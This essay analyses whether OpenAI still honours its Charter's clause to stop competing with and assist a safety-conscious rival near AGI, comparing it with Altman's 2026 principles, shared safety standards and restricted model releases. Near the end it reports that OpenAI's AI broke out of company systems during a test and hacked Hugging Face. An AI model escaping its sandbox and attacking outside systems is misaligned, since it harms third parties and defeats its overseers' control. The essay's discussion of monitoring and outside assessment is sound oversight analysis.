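In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralized way, and that OpenAI wanted to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He had said much the same at OpenAI's launch in 2015, but he now meant access to products. None of the five principles commits OpenAI to publishing research, even the safety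 research that OpenAI had expected in its Charter to become more important to share.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* pointed out that Altman offered access to AI, rather than a variety of competing providers, as the alternative to concentrated power. A single company could meet that standard by selling AI to everybody.

The closest parallel to the assist clause appears under resilience. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they had solved serious problems of alignment, safety or society "before proceeding further". This covers more situations than the Charter's pledge, since it doesn't require a rival to be close to AGI. But OpenAI would stop alongside the others and then continue, whereas the Charter offered to stop competing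 with the rival and assist it. Like the publication clause, the passage is a forecast, and Altman did not say what would start such a period or who would decide when it ended.

Under adaptability, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed. He could imagine having to trade some empowerment for more resilience, meaning some of users' freedom for more protection from danger. That trade could justify keeping a dangerous model from customers. index.vn, which compared the 2018 and 2026 texts, called the change on competition a 180-degree shift and misread this passage as implying that OpenAI would put being competitive ahead of AI for everyone.

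The comparison also included a count of AGI mentions, with twelve in the Charter and two in the new principles. The count is correct, but it doesn't prove much, because Altman also wrote about superintelligence and "truly general AI". The point about verbs was more persuasive. In 2018 OpenAI mostly wrote about what it would do, while in 2026 Altman more often wrote about what he believed or what governments might consider.

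### Whether OpenAI has withdrawn the clause

The blogger caput, in *Their principles*, described the clause as a promise "to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome" and said it was gone, without even an amendment. This was wrong, because OpenAI's Charter page still included the clause, word for word, on 16 August 2026, almost four months after Altman's post. Altman had not said that the principles replaced the Charter, and silently repealing the clause would also have broken his new promise to be open about such changes. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a withdrawal by the beginning of December.

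But it is now less clear which document governs OpenAI's conduct. On the Charter page, OpenAI describes the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. In a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guided its work, and linked to Altman's post. The five principles do not forbid standing aside for a rival, so OpenAI could follow both documents. If the two conflicted, its staff would have no rule for choosing between them.

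The clause is still on the page, but that is also weak evidence that OpenAI means to keep it. On the same page, OpenAI still says that "today" it publishes most of its AI research. That was a fair description in 2018, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice since withholding GPT-4's method. OpenAI has left that outdated sentence in place for years, and it may have left the clause there without thinking about it too.

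Some of the confusion may come from a similar name. Willison (2026) traced the history of an "AGI clause" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI. That clause appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman's post. The clause concerned who could profit from AGI and was unrelated to yielding to a competitor.

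The Charter once had some legal weight inside the company. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quoted the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier commercial arm, which put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Managers who wanted to stop competing could have cited that agreement to angry investors. OpenAI restructured in 2025. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose, describes a newer safeguard under which directors consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. If so, the assist clause matters to the extent that the directors think stopping would serve the mission.

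The Not For Private Gain campaign had earlier quoted Brockman, in *An Open Letter*, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Someone who takes him at his word could argue that the mission would sometimes require OpenAI to yield even if it deleted the pledge to stop competing. But directors who believed that OpenAI was the safest laboratory would conclude from the same mission that it should keep competing.

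### The argument that the trigger has been met

*Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a short essay summarised by the site daily.dev, argues that OpenAI now technically meets the clause's condition and should stop competing. It reasons that Altman's forecasts have shortened to put AGI about two years away, and that OpenAI's best GPT models trail those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that at least one of those rivals is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

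Altman's forecast supports the argument less than it seems to. The Charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that a particular project succeeds within two years. If Altman means that there is a 50% chance that anyone will build AGI within two years, no single laboratory can have a higher chance than that. Anthropic would therefore not meet the condition, even if everyone agreed that it was in the lead.

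He may also have been using a different definition of AGI from the Charter's. The essayist complained that the definition keeps shifting. That is a fair criticism of the industry, but it weakens an argument that applies a date given for one definition to another.

The leaderboards are even weaker evidence. They rank released models by their performance on selected tests or by users' preferences, so they leave out models still in training, and a small lead can disappear with the next release. A company could also lead every leaderboard while AGI was still ten years away.

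OpenAI, however, claims an advantage in computing power. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, OpenAI told some investors in a note that it had outpaced Anthropic by "rapidly and consistently" adding capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious reason to reassure its investors, but if the claim is true, a rival with the better model today may not be the one more likely to build AGI.

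The argument is stronger if OpenAI's leaders put the chance that OpenAI itself will build AGI within two years at 60%. If they also admit that Anthropic is ahead, they can hardly give Anthropic less than 60%, and the trigger is met. They could avoid this conclusion by reading "success" as being first. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, with a 35% chance that Anthropic is first, 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. No laboratory then has a better-than-even chance of being first, although AGI is probably close and Anthropic is the favourite. On this reading, the clause would rarely apply to a close race between three companies, which is the kind of race OpenAI said it was worried about.

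OpenAI does not seem to have answered the essay or publicly stated what odds it gives any rival. The essayist mainly cared about the gaps between the company's founding ideals and its incentives, and between its marketing and its behaviour. That criticism still holds even though the technical argument fails. OpenAI tells the public that AGI is near and has promised to act on its estimate of a rival's progress, so it ought to be able to say what that estimate is.

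### The rival most likely to qualify

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious project, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had fought for the clause when he worked at OpenAI. In *OpenAI #16*, part of his long-running commentary on the company from the standpoint of AI risk, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a fuller account of how Amodei discovered Microsoft's veto over mergers in June 2019. According to that account, Altman had agreed to preserve the clause, and when Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the veto was in the contract. Amodei then read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

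This is largely Amodei's account, and he now runs a competitor. It still matters because, in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a pledge to yield helps mainly when the rival believes it. Amodei, whose laboratory is the most likely to benefit from OpenAI's pledge, believes OpenAI gutted it within fifteen months of making it.

OpenAI's conduct since then has given him little reason to change his mind. When it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, it asked investors to stop backing Anthropic, Musk's xAI, the search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. The Information reported the request, citing two people with direct knowledge of it, and said that investors had no contractual obligation to comply and would face no penalty if they didn't.

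The Charter allows OpenAI to compete hard until a rival comes close to AGI, so the request did not break the assist clause. But the request fits badly with the Charter's opening statement that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. A laboratory that expected to assist a careful rival one day would have some reason to want that rival well funded.

### Slowing together and yielding alone

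Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

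Altman did not say that OpenAI would stand aside for Anthropic, and Amodei had not asked for that. Laboratories that slow down together can keep their relative positions, whereas the assist clause would have OpenAI stop competing and help another project build AGI. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman's post of 14 September also named two ways in which AI could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become concentrated in one person or company. The assist clause addresses the first danger but may worsen the second, because the leading company would gain its main competitor's help.

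OpenAI developed its position in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November credited to Altman, Brockman and the company. The essay proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. It also proposed that developers should have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI said it believed in "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", a passage quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*. In the Charter, OpenAI had treated competition late in AGI development as the danger and offered to stop competing, but it now wanted many companies to keep competing under the same restraints.

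The racing model gives a rough comparison of the two approaches. The table keeps the earlier assumptions: no team knows how capable anyone is, *μ* is 0.5, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. It represents a shared standard as a rule that no team's safety level may fall below 0.6.

| | Chance of disaster with two laboratories | With five |
|---|---|---|
| All compete freely | 75% | 90% |
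| One stands aside | 0% | 87.5% |
| All accept the minimum standard | 40% | 40% |

Yielding to a competitor does far more good than a moderate shared standard when there are two laboratories, but almost no good when there are five. The standard works equally well in both cases. Several companies were building frontier models in 2026, which favours the shared standard.

A laboratory can gain by breaking the rule. If one of two laboratories keeps its safety at 0.6 and the other ignores the rule, the second does best by cutting its safety to about 0.48. It then wins 72% of the time instead of 50%, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 49%. OpenAI described a similar problem after it stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September while it improved their safety and security. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported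 that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

The pause is better evidence than the assist clause has been so far that OpenAI is willing to make sacrifices, because OpenAI actually made one. But OpenAI chose when to stop, and it gave nothing to a rival. OpenAI can also honour the assist clause without anyone else's agreement, whereas shared standards need competitors to join and governments to tolerate the arrangement. Competition law made even a shared version of the clause risky.

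A common standard also requires a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on 22 November for developers to agree on one, and OpenAI then suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations. It promised to publish its own progress on perplexity, although competitors could learn from it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. By this measure, GPT-2 had looked like a great advance when tested on one collection of Wikipedia articles and a tiny one when tested on another, so developers would have to agree on the test text as well as the threshold. Perplexity also does not show what a model will do once it can act on the internet, which may be why OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers could still monitor the model.

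OpenAI ended the essay by saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over the future, and asked the other leading laboratories to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this is a larger promise than the assist clause, which assumes that somebody will build AGI. But OpenAI didn't say how to tell whether a way of building superintelligence would surrender control. A company that decides its own method is safe enough could therefore keep building without breaking the promise, even if a rival were more careful.

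### GPT-2 and the restricted models of 2026

Altman also returned to GPT-2 in his April principles. He wrote that OpenAI's nervousness about releasing the weights was, in retrospect, obviously "a misplaced worry", but that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive systems and learning from each. A year earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as an example of the approach it was leaving behind. Brundage had objected that the staged release was already iterative, a view closer to Altman's later account.

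The word "misplaced" is less fair, because a worry can be reasonable when nobody knows what will happen and still turn out to be unfounded. Elsewhere in the principles, Altman favoured "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence came in, which describes OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 well.

In 2026 AI laboratories again kept powerful models from the public. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI now had a kind of evidence it had lacked in 2019. In July it revealed that its AI had broken out of the company's systems during a cybersecurity test, reached the web and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Information wrote that it was easy to see the disclosure as a "we're so good it's scary" marketing flex, and that some commentators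 had.

Many researchers had made the same accusation about GPT-2, but it fits this case less well. In 2019 OpenAI showed journalists selected samples and described possible harms. This time Hugging Face was a real victim, and it disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A company looking for flattering publicity would be unlikely to choose to have its software break into another business. The Information's headline was about how much the hack had frightened OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's staff had also worried privately about GPT-2, although outsiders learned the details only later.

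Withholding a model can prevent some misuse while still helping a laboratory's business and adding to the pressure to race. The comparison on index.vn listed the "highly capable and tightly controlled Mythos" among the achievements behind investors' growing interest in Anthropic, whose value on secondary markets had reached about $1 trillion, compared with around $850 billion for OpenAI. After Mythos was announced, OpenAI sent investors a note about its computing power. Few people could use the model, but OpenAI's investors had heard of it, and OpenAI felt it had to respond. Rivals had similarly learned from the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3 what was possible, without getting the finished model.

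The September pause went further than anything OpenAI did with GPT-2. In 2019 it finished training the model before deciding what to release, and it kept working on language models throughout. In 2026 it stopped training and testing as well. The risk was also different from the one OpenAI had feared with GPT-2, which was misuse by malicious people. The July break-in happened during a test, before any customer was involved, and withholding a model from the public does not protect against that. The incident resembles Alexander's 2015 worry about builders losing control of their own systems more than GPT-2 did.

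More people could also overrule OpenAI's management than in 2019. In September, the campaign Not For Private Gain reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs the non-profit's safety and security committee, had testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The campaign called this limited evidence that the non-profit was trying to do its job. Nobody who described the GPT-2 decision to Shevlane mentioned a body with the power to overrule management.

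Outsiders have also gained closer access to OpenAI's work. Cornell, Middlebury and the other partners who studied GPT-2 received a finished model under contract. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements cover secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, the handling of disputes, conflicts of interest, and delays before publication. OpenAI chose the assessors, as it had chosen its GPT-2 partners. But assessors who can examine the monitoring systems and question employees can check a claim of danger better than the academics who, in February 2019, had a technical paper, a small model and some samples of GPT-2's writing.
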